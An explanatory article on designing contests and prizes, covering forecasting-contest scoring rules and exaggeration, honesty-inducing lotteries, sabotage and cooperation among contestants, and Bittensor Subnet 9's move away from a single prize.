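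The organiser can also choose more winners. Suppose eight contestants compete, and strong ones again average twice as much as weak ones. With up to five winners, each winner has a 67 percent chance of being strong. With six, weak contestants stop gambling against strong ones, so no weak contestant beats a strong one. If the organiser gains as much from each strong winner as they lose from each weak one, six winners is the best number, even though the sixth is weak about 85 percent of the time. If contestants could not gamble, four would be best.

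If there is only one place to fill, the organiser can draw lots among the top few. In the example, choosing at random among the top five gives the same 67 percent chance of a strong winner as choosing the top scorer, and contestants take less risk. A maximum score does not help, because weak contestants can gamble on reaching the maximum.

### Looking for a breakthrough or for talent

An organiser who wants one excellent product and can ignore the failures should usually offer a single prize to a large field. Each extra entrant adds another attempt and encourages everyone to take bigger risks. *Winning ways* suggests that such an organiser could even subsidise entry. *Search Contests* (2026) found that the prize that is best for society rises if exceptional ideas become more valuable while the average idea does not, but stays the same if every possible idea improves by the same amount.

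This advice assumes that contestants take risks in the work itself, such as trying an untested engine design, rather than gambling on the judge's taste or on quirks of the test.

An organiser who relies on every entry has a reason to share the prize money more widely. Investors, for example, hold losing funds as well as winning ones, so they bear the losses from failed gambles. Kim and colleagues find that an organiser who dislikes variable results always faces a trade-off, because a single prize brings in at least as much effort as shared prizes but makes the results more variable.

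An organiser who wants to identify talent should use a smaller field, more winners or a lottery among the best few. It also helps to look at contestants' average scores over many contests, which measure ability better than a single win because fair gambles do not change them. A company could therefore buy the winning design from one contest but hire people on their longer record.

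## Forecasting contests and exaggerated predictions

Entrants in a forecasting contest can take a risk without any extra work, since someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can write 100 percent. The organiser usually wants to get accurate forecasts and identify the best forecaster, and paying only the winner can make both harder.

### Proper scoring rules

An event either happens or it doesn't, so nobody can check directly whether a forecast of 70 percent was right. Since the 1950s, forecasters have used scoring rules, which turn a forecast and an outcome into a number of points. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the score a forecaster expects to get on average is highest only when they report exactly what they believe.

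The most common example is the quadratic score, or Brier score. If a forecaster reports y, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is 1 − (y − x)². A forecaster who believes the probability is p expects an average score of

1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when y = p. If Ana believes an event has a 55 percent chance, she expects 0.7525 points for reporting 0.55 and 0.7489 for reporting 0.61. Many contests drop the "1 −" and add up the squared errors, so the lowest total wins.

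Another proper rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, because someone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity.

If an organiser pays $100 per point, Ana earns the most on average by being honest. MacKay (2025) warns in *Who has the best probabilities* that this holds only if the payment rises in a straight line with the score. A bonus for passing a threshold removes this incentive to be honest, and a single prize for the top score is such a bonus, because Ana must beat her best rival's score to win it.

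### Why the top score rewards exaggeration

Suppose Ana believes an event has a 55 percent chance of happening and knows that Ben, her only rival, will report 0.60. If she reports 0.55, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, a 45 percent chance. If she reports 0.61, she wins if it does happen, a 55 percent chance. The exaggeration lowers her average score by 0.0036 points and raises her chance of the prize by 10 percentage points.

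An honest expert can even have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice cannot win with any report between 0.1 and 0.9, but she wins half the time if she reports more than 0.9 or less than 0.1.

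Forecasters usually don't know what their rivals will report. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied two forecasters who care about both their scores and beating each other. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one.

Suppose Ben's report is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If Ana reports y, she beats him with probability y if the event happens and 1 − y if it doesn't, so her chance of winning is p·y + (1 − p)(1 − y). If she cares only about winning and p is above 0.5, she should report 1. If she gives equal weight to her score and to winning, her best report is 2p − 0.5, as long as that is between 0 and 1. She then reports 0.60 when her belief is 0.55, 0.90 when it is 0.70, and 1 when it is 0.75 or higher.

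Lichtendahl and Winkler also show how a decision maker can correct for the exaggeration. Someone who knows how much Ana cares about winning can infer from her report of 0.90 that she believes the probability is 0.70. But she would report 1 for any belief of 0.75 or higher, so a decision maker who sees a 1 can't tell which of those beliefs she holds.

Exaggeration does not always make the combined forecast worse. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2013 model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Averaging tends to pull forecasts too far towards the middle, and exaggeration offsets this. The paper responds that better ways of combining forecasts already make this correction and work best with honest reports.

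### Leaders do the opposite

A forecaster who is well ahead wants less risk. MacKay was leading a 2010 World Cup contest in his university's mathematics department with a few matches to go. To make sure he would not lose, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. His forecasts were almost identical to the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place turned out to have been submitting all along. MacKay won by 0.002 points per match. He estimates that a margin of about 0.02 would have been good evidence that he was the best forecaster.

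The department later switched to log scores, and some players who were behind near the end put 100% probability on one result and finished with a score of minus infinity. MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match, so nobody knows who is leading.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that having many events does not always make forecasters honest, although many people had assumed it would. In its example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event and the others know nothing, so their honest report would be 0.5.

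Suppose Ana is the informed forecaster and there are 32 events, each with one outcome that is 90 percent likely. If she reports 0.9 for the likely outcomes, she beats the others when more than 70 percent of them occur. If she reports 0.7, she needs more than 60 percent. Hedging this way cuts her risk of losing from about 1 in 1,200 to less than 1 in 100,000. The gain is small, but hedging is still her better choice, so the organiser receives forecasts that are 20 percentage points off.

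Monroe and colleagues also found that two rivals will forecast nearly honestly if each is unsure what the other will report and neither expects to win much more than half the time. A small gain in score then raises the chance of winning by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so maximising the score is close to maximising the chance of winning. The researchers expect this not to hold with three or more strong forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others and so has a reason to exaggerate.

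### March Mania

Kaggle's March Machine Learning Mania is an annual contest to predict the results of the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams, and Kaggle scores the predictions for the games that take place.

Andrew Landgraf, a statistician at the research organisation Battelle, won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors. The blog post *wisdom of week 20* (2017) reproduces part of his interview with Kaggle. He built one model of the games and another of his rivals' likely entries, based on entries from 2015. He then simulated the tournament and everyone's entries 10,000 times and looked for the forecasts that most often finished in the top five, the places that won prizes that year.

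Landgraf estimated that his honest forecasts would have had a 15 percent chance of a prize, compared with 25 percent for his optimised forecasts. The second figure was for two entries, which the rules allowed, so part of the gain came from having a second try. If Ana thinks one game is an even match, she can submit two entries that differ only in that game, one giving the first team a 100 percent chance and the other giving it 0. One of them must be right about that game, and its average squared error over 63 games is 0.004 lower than that of an honest entry.

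Landgraf told Battelle, in *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*, that luck plays a big role and that the goal is to maximise it. Arfa (2015), whose team came 79th out of 341 in the 2015 contest, noted that most of the top teams and most of the bottom teams had gambled by manually adjusting a few predictions.

LaRock (2026), in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*, gives the opposite advice. He was tempted to lower a favourite's 93 percent chance because upsets happen, but worked out that any such change makes the score worse on average. Lowering 0.93 to 0.85 would add 0.0064 to the expected squared error for that game, if 0.93 was right. He left his model's forecasts alone and came 21st out of 3,485 entries. Both men are right for their own goals, since LaRock's argument is about the average score and Landgraf's is about the chance of a prize.

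### The prediction tournament paradox

Even if everyone is honest, the most accurate forecaster may be unlikely to win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, showed this with a simulated contest:

1. There are 100 yes-or-no questions. Their true probabilities are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each level.
2. There are 300 contestants, whose typical errors are spread evenly from 0 to 0.3.
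3. A contestant with a typical error of 0.1 reports the true probability plus or minus 0.1, each with a one-half chance on every question. Reports cannot go below 0 or above 1.
4. The lowest total of squared errors wins.

In a one-on-one comparison, a contestant with an error of 0.1 beats one with an error of 0.2 about 92 percent of the time. But in the full contest, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won.

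The best forecasters all report nearly the same numbers, so they get nearly the same score and together have about the same chance of winning as a single entry. The less accurate forecasters err in different directions, and there are so many of them that a few err towards the actual outcome on most of the questions.

In the simplest case, every true probability is 0.5, and a perfect forecaster has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who reports 0.4 or 0.6 at random averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15 percent of the time. If ten such people enter, the chance that at least one of them does is about 80 percent.

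A better forecaster is more likely to win when a contest has more questions. MacKay calculates that someone whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points has a 16 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2 percent chance over 400.

The paradox depends on how good the best contestants are. Aldous also tried raising everyone's error, so that the best contestant had an error of 0.1 or 0.15 instead of 0. The better forecasters were then the most likely to win again, though wins were still less concentrated among them than he had expected. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors. Real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which leaves fewer lucky outliers.

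Real contests show both skill and luck. Aldous quotes research on the forecasting tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which the top performers of one year stayed accurate in later years. The winners of the 2014 March Mania contest estimated in *Building an NCAA mens basketball predictive model and quantifying its success* (2014) that even their entry had at best about a 50 percent chance of finishing in the top ten out of more than 400.

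### A lottery that rewards honesty

Witkowski and colleagues looked for a rule that pays only one person but still makes honest forecasting the best strategy. Their rule, Event Lotteries Forecasting (ELF), uses forecasters' scores to set their chances in a lottery. It builds on *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, a 2004 paper by Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak, in which each forecaster's payment depends on how far their score is above or below the average of the others' scores.

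With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the lottery for an event with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (i's score − the average score of the others).

Each forecaster starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to their score relative to the others. The gains and losses cancel out, so the chances always add up to one.

If Ana again believes 0.55 and Ben reports 0.60, her chances are as follows.

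| Ana's report | Her chance if the event happens | Her chance if it doesn't | Her average chance | Her chance if the top score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 47.9% | 52.9% | 50.1% | 45% |
| 0.61 | 50.4% | 49.4% | 49.9% | 55% |
| 1.00 | 58.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% | 55% |

Ana does best to report honestly because her chance of winning is her own score divided by n, plus an amount that her report cannot change. The report that maximises her average score therefore also maximises her chance of winning. This holds whatever Ben reports, even if she thinks he knows more than she does, and whether or not she likes risk, since she either wins the prize or doesn't. The organiser must subtract the rivals' scores rather than divide by the total of all scores. Because that total differs between outcomes, dividing by it would give Ana a reason to distort her report.

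For a contest with many events, the organiser proceeds in four steps:

1. Collect everyone's forecasts for all the events.
2. When the outcomes are in, work out everyone's chances for each event with the formula.
3. Draw a winner for each event.
4. Give the whole prize to whoever has won the most events, drawing lots if there is a tie.

Witkowski and colleagues now call this version I-ELF, and use "ELF" for a simpler one that averages each person's chances across all the events and holds a single draw. ELF rewards honesty even if the events are related, but with n forecasters it gives nobody more than a 2/n chance of winning. With 100 forecasters, a perfect one would lose at least 98 percent of the time. Under I-ELF, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 percent as the number of events grows.

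I-ELF requires the events to be independent. Forecasters must also believe that learning about one event, or about what others forecast for it, would tell them nothing about the rest. Under these conditions, winning an extra event always improves a forecaster's chance of the prize, and the average improvement is the same whether or not that event happens.

Election forecasts for neighbouring states break this assumption. Suppose Ana thinks a party has a 50 percent chance in one state, and that if it wins there, it will probably do well everywhere. If the forecasting contest will be close in that case, winning one more event might be twice as likely to decide the prize as it would be if the party lost. Her best report is then 0.67. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that asking the questions one at a time eases the problem, because forecasters can take earlier outcomes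 into account in later answers.

### Why the rule needs chance

A contest rule is strictly truthful if an honest report gives a forecaster a better chance of winning than any other report, whatever the forecaster believes about the events and the rivals. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule, one that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes, can be strictly truthful.

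The proof rests on counting the possible results of a report. With one event and the rivals' reports fixed, any report by Ana leads to one of four results: she always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. But she could hold infinitely many beliefs between 0 and 1, so at least two of them, say 0.55 and 0.56, must lead to the same result when reported. If she believes 0.55, reporting 0.56 does just as well. With more events there are more possible results, but still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

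The theorem allows deterministic rules under which honesty is never worse than lying. Always giving the prize to Ana is one such rule, but it is useless for finding the best forecaster. A lottery avoids the problem because a tiny change in a report can change the chance of winning by a tiny amount.

### How many events it takes

The lottery makes it harder to find the best forecaster. Suppose one of 100 forecasters is always exactly right and the other 99 are always completely wrong. Under I-ELF, the perfect forecaster has only a 2 percent chance of winning each event, and each of the others has a chance of just under 1 percent. Over 100 events, the perfect forecaster wins two on average, but there is a more than 80 percent chance that at least one of the others wins four or more.

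Frongillo and colleagues proposed multiplicative weights, a rule from machine learning that needs fewer events when there are many forecasters. The organiser adds up each forecaster's quadratic scores and holds one draw, which a forecaster with a total score of Q wins with probability proportional to exp(ηQ). The organiser chooses η, which sets how strongly the draw favours high scores.

This rule is only approximately truthful. If η is below 0.25, a forecaster always does worse by reporting a probability more than 4η away from their belief. With η = 0.0025, a forecaster's best report is therefore within one percentage point of their belief. A single event then changes a forecaster's chance of winning so little that the chance rises almost linearly with the score, as it does under ELF.

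A small η also makes the draw favor high scorers less strongly. After 1,000 events, a forecaster who averages 0.1 points more per event than a rival is 100 points ahead, but only about 1.3 times as likely to win.

The table shows how many events are enough to give at least a 95 percent chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The figures come from putting these values into Frongillo and colleagues' formulas.

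| Forecasters | Top score wins, if everyone is honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 29,600 | 119,800 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

The number of events needed grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters under I-ELF, but only with the logarithm of that number under the other two rules. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that strategic behaviour increases the number of events needed by only a constant factor, but here that factor is more than 100. With ten forecasters, I-ELF has the better guarantee.

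These numbers of events are sufficient, but a real contest might need far fewer. But the goal is loose, because someone whose forecasts are typically off by 30 percentage points is within 0.1 of perfect accuracy. March Mania has 63 games in each tournament, far fewer than any of these guarantees require.

Frongillo and colleagues assume that events are independent and that forecasters would not change their minds after seeing their rivals' forecasts. The second assumption is unrealistic if some contestants have better information than others. Witkowski and colleagues also assume independence, but they do not need the second assumption.

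### Scoring against other forecasters

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either lottery, partly because organisers don't want to add chance to the result. Their own rule, WOMAC ("wisdom of the most accurate crowd"), is deterministic and replaces the yes-or-no outcome with an estimate of the event's true probability.

To score Ana on one question, the organiser sets aside her forecasts and finds which other forecasters were most accurate on the other questions. The organiser then averages their forecasts for this question, and Ana's error is the squared distance between her forecast and that average. The forecaster with the lowest total error wins. In the researchers' tests, averaging the forecasts of roughly the top 5 percent worked best.

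Suppose an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens. Ana reported 0.06 and Ben reported 0.50. If their reports are scored against the outcome, Ana's squared error is 0.88 and Ben's is 0.25. If they are scored instead against the best other forecasters' average of 0.04, Ana's squared error is 0.0004 and Ben's is 0.21.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested the rule on past forecasts from 1,683 people who had each answered 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and from 304 people who had answered most of 58 questions in an IARPA programme. They scored everyone on between 5 and 40 randomly chosen questions, then checked how well the scores predicted each person's squared error on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted this error better than ordinary scores did in both groups. These people were not competing under WOMAC, so we can't tell from the data whether it makes forecasters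 more honest.

The theoretical case for honesty covers an ideal contest, in which the organiser knows the true probabilities and scores everyone against them. Honesty is then an equilibrium under these assumptions:

- The questions are independent and similar in kind.
- Forecasters' errors are independent of each other once the truth is given.
- Each forecaster thinks the truth is most likely to be at their own estimate, and less likely the further away it is in any direction.

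Ana then does best by reporting her own estimate, because any other report is likely to be further from the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues did not prove that honesty is an equilibrium under WOMAC itself, where the reference is only an estimate.

This result is compatible with the theorem that no deterministic rule is strictly truthful. A strictly truthful rule makes honesty strictly best whatever the rivals report, while the WOMAC result is only that honesty is best when the rivals are honest too and beliefs have a particular shape. The theorem's counting argument also relies on a finite number of outcomes, but in the ideal contest the true value could be any number. With real yes-or-no events and fixed rival reports, the number of outcomes is finite, so the theorem does apply to WOMAC.

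WOMAC may also be easier to manipulate with false identities. Ana's own forecasts never count towards her reference, but forecasts from a second account can. With 1,683 forecasters, the top 5 percent is about 84 people, so one extra account hardly matters. With 41 forecasters, the top 5 percent is two people. If Ana's second account copies her forecasts and is one of those two, it makes up half of the reference for her main account.

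## Sharing, helping and sabotage among contestants

Contestants can also affect each other's entries by sharing what they know, keeping it secret or sabotaging rivals' work. Suppose Ana and three equally able rivals compete for $100,000, and Ana discovers that a popular method is a dead end. If she tells the others, each of them saves $2,000 of wasted work, but her chance of winning falls from 25 to 22 percent. The four together would be $6,000 better off, because the prize is the same whoever wins it. But Ana would lose $3,000 on average, so she keeps quiet.

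Contestants keep advice and partial results private for the same reason. Under a piece rate, Ana would lose nothing by sharing them, because her pay would not depend on what the others produced. If the organiser split a fixed budget in proportion to output, she would lose a little, because a rival's gain would shrink her share.

### Effort and sabotage rise together

A contestant can win by scoring higher or by making the others score lower. The economist Edward Lazear added sabotage to the noisy tournament in a 1989 paper. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, use a simple version with three contestants, in which contestant i's output is

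yᵢ = eᵢ + εᵢ − (sⱼ + sₖ).

Here eᵢ is the contestant's effort, εᵢ is luck, and sⱼ and sₖ are the two rivals' amounts of sabotage. Luck is equally likely to be any number from −60 to 60. Putting in e units of effort costs e²/70, and committing s units of sabotage costs s²/20.

One more unit of effort raises a contestant's own output by one, and one more unit of sabotage lowers both rivals' output by one. Either way the contestant gains one unit on each rival, which raises the chance of winning by 1/120. If the winner earns Δ more than each loser, that is worth Δ/120. Contestants do more of each until one more unit costs that much:

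- 2e/70 = Δ/120, so e = 7Δ/24
- 2s/20 = Δ/120, so s = Δ/12.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Average output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| 96 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| 144 | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| 192 | 56 | 16 | 24 |

With a gap of 192, each of the three contestants puts in 56 units of effort and loses 32 of them, more than half, to the rivals' sabotage. The sabotage doesn't improve anyone's rank, because all three do equal damage.

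For a given budget, winner-takes-all creates the widest possible gap between winning and losing, so it gives contestants the most reason both to work and to sabotage each other. The formulas stop applying above a gap of about 213, because effort and sabotage together would then cost each contestant more than they could expect to gain.

### Attacking one rival among many

In this model a single act of sabotage hurts every rival, as when someone corrupts data that all the others use. Sabotage can also target one rival. In 1994 the ex-husband of the American figure skater Tonya Harding arranged an attack that injured her rival Nancy Kerrigan, to keep Kerrigan off the Olympic team.

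A contestant gains less from sabotaging one rival as the field grows, because all the remaining rivals share the benefit. If n equally able people compete for $100,000 and Ana forces one of them out, her chance of winning rises from 1/n to 1/(n − 1).

| Entrants | Ana's chance before | Her chance after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | $50,000 |
| 4 | 25% | 33.3% | $8,333 |
| 10 | 10% | 11.1% | $1,111 |
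| 100 | 1% | 1.01% | $10 |

If Ana sabotages one rival in a contest with ten entrants, the other eight gain as much as she does without taking any risk. Working harder avoids this drawback because a better entry improves her position against everyone.

The calculation changes if there is a favourite. Suppose one entrant has a 60 percent chance of winning, and Ana and nine others have 4 percent each. If the favourite drops out, Ana's chance rises to 10 percent, which is worth $6,000 to her. If one of the others drops out instead and the rest pick up that person's chance in proportion to their own, she gains less than $200. In a large field, then, sabotage is mostly a worry for the leaders.

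Harbring and Irlenbusch report that the number of contestants had almost no effect on behaviour in their earlier experiments. This doesn't contradict the argument because, as Carpenter and colleagues point out, sabotage in nearly all such experiments lowers everybody else's output, which is as useful in a large group as in a small one.

### Sabotage in the laboratory

People hide sabotage, so it is hard to measure in real workplaces. Harbring and Irlenbusch had 336 students play a 30-round game in groups of one employer and three workers. The employer chose the workers' total pay, either 300 or 600, and the gap between the best worker's pay and the others', from 0 to 192. The workers then chose their effort and sabotage. The employer earned 3 for each unit of output, minus 30 percent of the workers' total pay.

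The table shows averages from the main version of the game.

| | Equal pay | Extra pay for the best worker |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 24.9 | 37.9 |
| Sabotage | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Output | 13.6 | 16.0 |

When the best worker was rewarded, effort was about 50% higher, but output was less than 20% higher. Employers chose the pay, so the comparison between the two columns is not perfectly controlled. In statistical tests that allowed for the level of pay, both effort and sabotage still rose with the pay gap. Effort rose about two-fifths as fast as the model predicts, and sabotage about half as fast. Workers also committed some sabotage under equal pay, when it earned them nothing.

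Paying everyone more did not reduce sabotage. When total pay was 600 instead of 300 and the pay gap was the same, workers put in about 9 more units of effort, apparently to repay the employer's generosity. Working harder and sabotaging less both please the employer, but only working harder helps a worker win.

In the main version of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, the instructions called the two activities "A" and "B". When they were called "work" and "sabotage" instead, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the drop came under equal pay. When the best worker earned extra, sabotage fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

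When all four players could send each other text messages, sabotage fell to 4.4 and output more than doubled, from 15.4 to 34.7. This was largely because groups gave up the contest. Employers offered equal pay 60 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent without messages. The benefit for effort and sabotage disappeared in the last round, when players had no later rounds to consider. In another version, where sabotage was impossible, employers rewarded the best worker about 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent in the main version.

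People may also work less because they expect sabotage. In Carpenter and colleagues' envelope-stuffing experiment, every student earned up to $1 per envelope, depending on its quality, and some groups competed for an extra $25. The table gives average production per person according to the independent letter carrier, so the students' false reports do not affect it.

| Payment | Envelopes | Envelopes adjusted for quality |
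|---|---|---|
| Piece rate only | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| Bonus, with no say for rivals | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Bonus, with rivals' reports counting | 12.3 | 9.6 |

The bonus raised output when rivals had no say in who won it. When rivals did have a say, students produced less than they had without any bonus. Nobody destroyed any envelopes, so the whole drop came from students working more slowly or less carefully. Only 60 percent of the students whose rivals had a say expected the others to report their output correctly, and the drop in quality-adjusted output disappears once the researchers control for that expectation. But the researchers asked about it after the work was over, so some students who had done badly may have claimed to expect misreporting as an excuse.

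Students systematically undercounted only the output of contestants who had produced more than they had, so a lead of four envelopes typically shrank to three.

### Helping at work and fouls on the pitch

Refusing to help resembles sabotage but is milder and much easier to ask people about. Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, used a 1988 survey of 839 employees at 23 Australian workplaces. Because people tend to overrate their own helpfulness, they relied on a question about whether colleagues refused to let other workers use their equipment, tools or machinery. They estimated the value of promotion in each workgroup from how far some members' earnings exceeded what their schooling, job and experience would predict.

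Workers helped each other less where the promotion prize was larger. In groups whose members had been in their jobs longer than usual, a typical worker had a 52 percent chance of saying that colleagues never refused to help. Raising the average prize from about $30 to $63 a week lowered this to 42 percent, or to 47 percent after allowing for how the prize combines with other working conditions. In the published version, Drago and Garvey (1998) also found that workers put more effort into their own tasks when promotion incentives were strong.

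The effect was weaker in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss targets. Supervisors may learn at these meetings who has been helpful and take it into account. Drago and Garvey cite William Whyte's 1956 study of General Electric's management training, a highly competitive programme in which trainees had to cooperate better than the others to win. An organiser who can see and reward help can therefore preserve some of it, although this means scoring contestants on more than their entries.

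Drago and Garvey note that companies that depend on cooperation may choose smaller prizes, so the survey doesn't prove that large prizes cause people to help less.

Football comes closer to an experiment, because the clubs did not choose the change in rewards. FIFA, the sport's governing body, raised the reward for a win from two points to three, while a draw still earned one. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared matches under the new rule with matches the same teams played in another competition, where the rewards had not changed. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch's summary, teams tended to field more forwards and take more shots, but also to field more defenders and collect more yellow cards. Carpenter and colleagues add that the teams scored no more goals than before. Defenders and yellow cards are rough measures of sabotage, since a team can add a defender just to protect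 a lead.

### Opening everyone's work during the contest

An organiser can't order contestants to help each other, but can publish what they submit. The laboratories of the Human Genome Project agreed to release each new stretch of DNA sequence within 24 hours of finding it, and had stable funding in return. Contestants who live off prizes have more to lose from sharing their work.

In an experiment reported in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) invited members of TopCoder to write a program for Harvard Medical School that would compare and label 100,000 genetic sequences quickly and accurately. They randomly assigned the 733 people who signed up to three groups of about 245, balanced for skill, and gave them two weeks. In all three groups, everyone could see everyone's scores.

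- In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end.
- In the open group, every submission appeared at once, and anyone could read and reuse it.
- In the mixed group, the code stayed hidden for the first week and was open from then on.

Each week, the top five in the closed group shared $1,000 in prizes. In the open group, half of the weekly money went to the top five and half to the people whose code the top five said they had used.

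| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different technical approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced participation, and participants in the open group reported working an average of 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. But the open group produced the best program, with less than a third as many submissions as the closed group. Nearly all of its active members read other people's code, averaging about 34 submissions each, and their scores rose together as each person built on the latest improvement. In the closed group, scores went up and down with no common pattern because each person made their own discoveries and mistakes.

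Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness always produces a better winner. This task suited small improvements to a known good approach. On a harder problem, the open group could gather around early successes and get stuck with a mediocre method, while somebody in the closed group might find a better one. They also ran each format only once, with large groups, so chance may have affected the top scores. Because they paid five prizes a week, the experiment doesn't show how much a single prize would have changed contestants' willingness to work in the open.

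### When success may be impossible

Publishing results can also discourage contestants. When nobody is sure that a contest's task can be done, each failure makes success look less likely, and a contestant who learns that the others have failed too may give up. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) studies how an organiser who needs only one success should divide the prize and announce results in such a contest.

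Suppose Ana and Ben have two rounds to win a $100,000 prize. The task has a one-half chance of being feasible. Each round of work costs a contestant $8,000 and, if the task is feasible, succeeds two-thirds of the time. The organiser announces the results after each round and gives the prize to the first to succeed, or splits it if both succeed in the same round.

Both work in the first round, because the chance of success is good enough. Two failures happen one time in nine if the task is feasible and every time if it is not, so if they both fail, the chance that it is feasible falls to 10 percent. If Ana worked again, she would succeed about 7 percent of the time. Even if Ben had dropped out and left her the whole prize, the round would be worth only $6,667 to her, so they both stop.

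Now suppose the organiser keeps all results secret until the end, and splits the prize equally between everyone who has succeeded by then.

1. After failing in the first round, Ana knows only her own result. She puts the chance that the task is feasible at 25 percent.
2. If she works again, she succeeds one time in six.
3. If she does succeed, the task must be feasible. Ben, with two rounds of his own, then succeeds eight times in nine, so she usually gets half the prize. Her average reward for succeeding is about $55,600.
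4. A second round is therefore worth about $9,300 to her, more than the $8,000 it costs.

Ben reasons in the same way, so both keep working. If the task is feasible, the chance that nobody succeeds falls from 1 in 9 to 1 in 81.

Both changes are necessary. If the organiser kept results secret but still paid only the first to succeed, Ana would have to allow for a one-in-six chance that Ben had already won, and a second round would be worth at most $5,556. If the organiser announced results but split the prize, two failures would be just as discouraging as before. Ana keeps going because Ben may have succeeded, which would mean that the task is feasible, and because she could still earn half the prize if he has.

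Halac and colleagues prove that if the organiser announces every success as soon as it happens, a single prize is better than any other way of sharing the money. This public contest with a single prize is also the best design when everyone knows that the task can be done, because a lack of successes then can't make contestants doubt it. When feasibility is in doubt, the secret contest with equal shares can be better, for example if the innovation is valuable enough. Among the announcement schedules they consider, the best contest can start with public results and a single prize, then switch to secrecy and equal shares if nobody has succeeded by a set date.

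The secret contest has drawbacks too. If Ana succeeds in the first round and Ben doesn't know, he spends another $8,000 on work that is no use to the organiser. Equal shares also reward false identities, as splitting ties does. The argument applies to contests in which an entry either succeeds or fails, and much less to a contest for the best essay or the fastest program, where contestants always have something to submit.

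### Subnet 9 and the end of its single prize

Bittensor's Subnet 9, a deployed language-model contest run by Macrocosmos, stopped paying only the best entry, partly because of secrecy. Its designers had already recognised that miners could profit by holding back better models. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Macrocosmos staff, lists two problems with the old system. Every miner needed enough computing power to hold an entire model, and the winner-takes-all rewards encouraged "model hoarding".

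Under the new system, IOTA, miners no longer train rival models. They train one large model together:

1. A central program assigns each miner a slice of the model, consisting of one or more of its layers.
2. Text passes through the slices in order, and each miner hands its results to the next. Corrections then travel back through the slices in the opposite direction, which is called a backward pass.
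3. From time to time, miners who work on the same slice combine their versions of it. New miners can join by copying the current version.
4. Validators pick miners at random, repeat part of their work and check that the results match. Miners don't know when a validator is watching.
5. Miners earn a reward in proportion to the number of backward passes they have completed.

Miners in this system have no reason to hoard their work, because they earn nothing for what they keep to themselves and none of them has a complete model of their own to hide.

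The drawback is that miners no longer compete on ideas. Validators can check the work only by reproducing it, so everyone has to follow the same procedure, and Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that miners currently can't improve the training method. The old contest let miners choose the method, and according to the same paper it produced models of up to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that beat established ones. The researchers are working on a way to credit each miner for how much they improve the model, but left it out of the first release.

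Relations between miners seem to have improved. In *What's left when the winner takes all?*, Kai, a communications manager in the Bittensor ecosystem, recalls Subnet 9's old community as "bustling" but "fractured", full of talented people with grievances. After the change, he says, people were friendlier and helped each other more often. He still thinks the single prize was useful at the start, because it attracted skilled miners and proved that they could do the work.

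All of this evidence comes from people with an interest in the project. Macrocosmos gives no figures for how many models miners hoarded or how much better those models were, though an operator has little reason to invent a flaw in its own contest. The reason miners became friendlier is less clear, because the pay and the task changed together. People who depend on each other's results need to cooperate however they are paid, and a new miner on a joint project has more questions that others can answer. A fair test of the effect of pay would have kept the old task and changed only the rewards.

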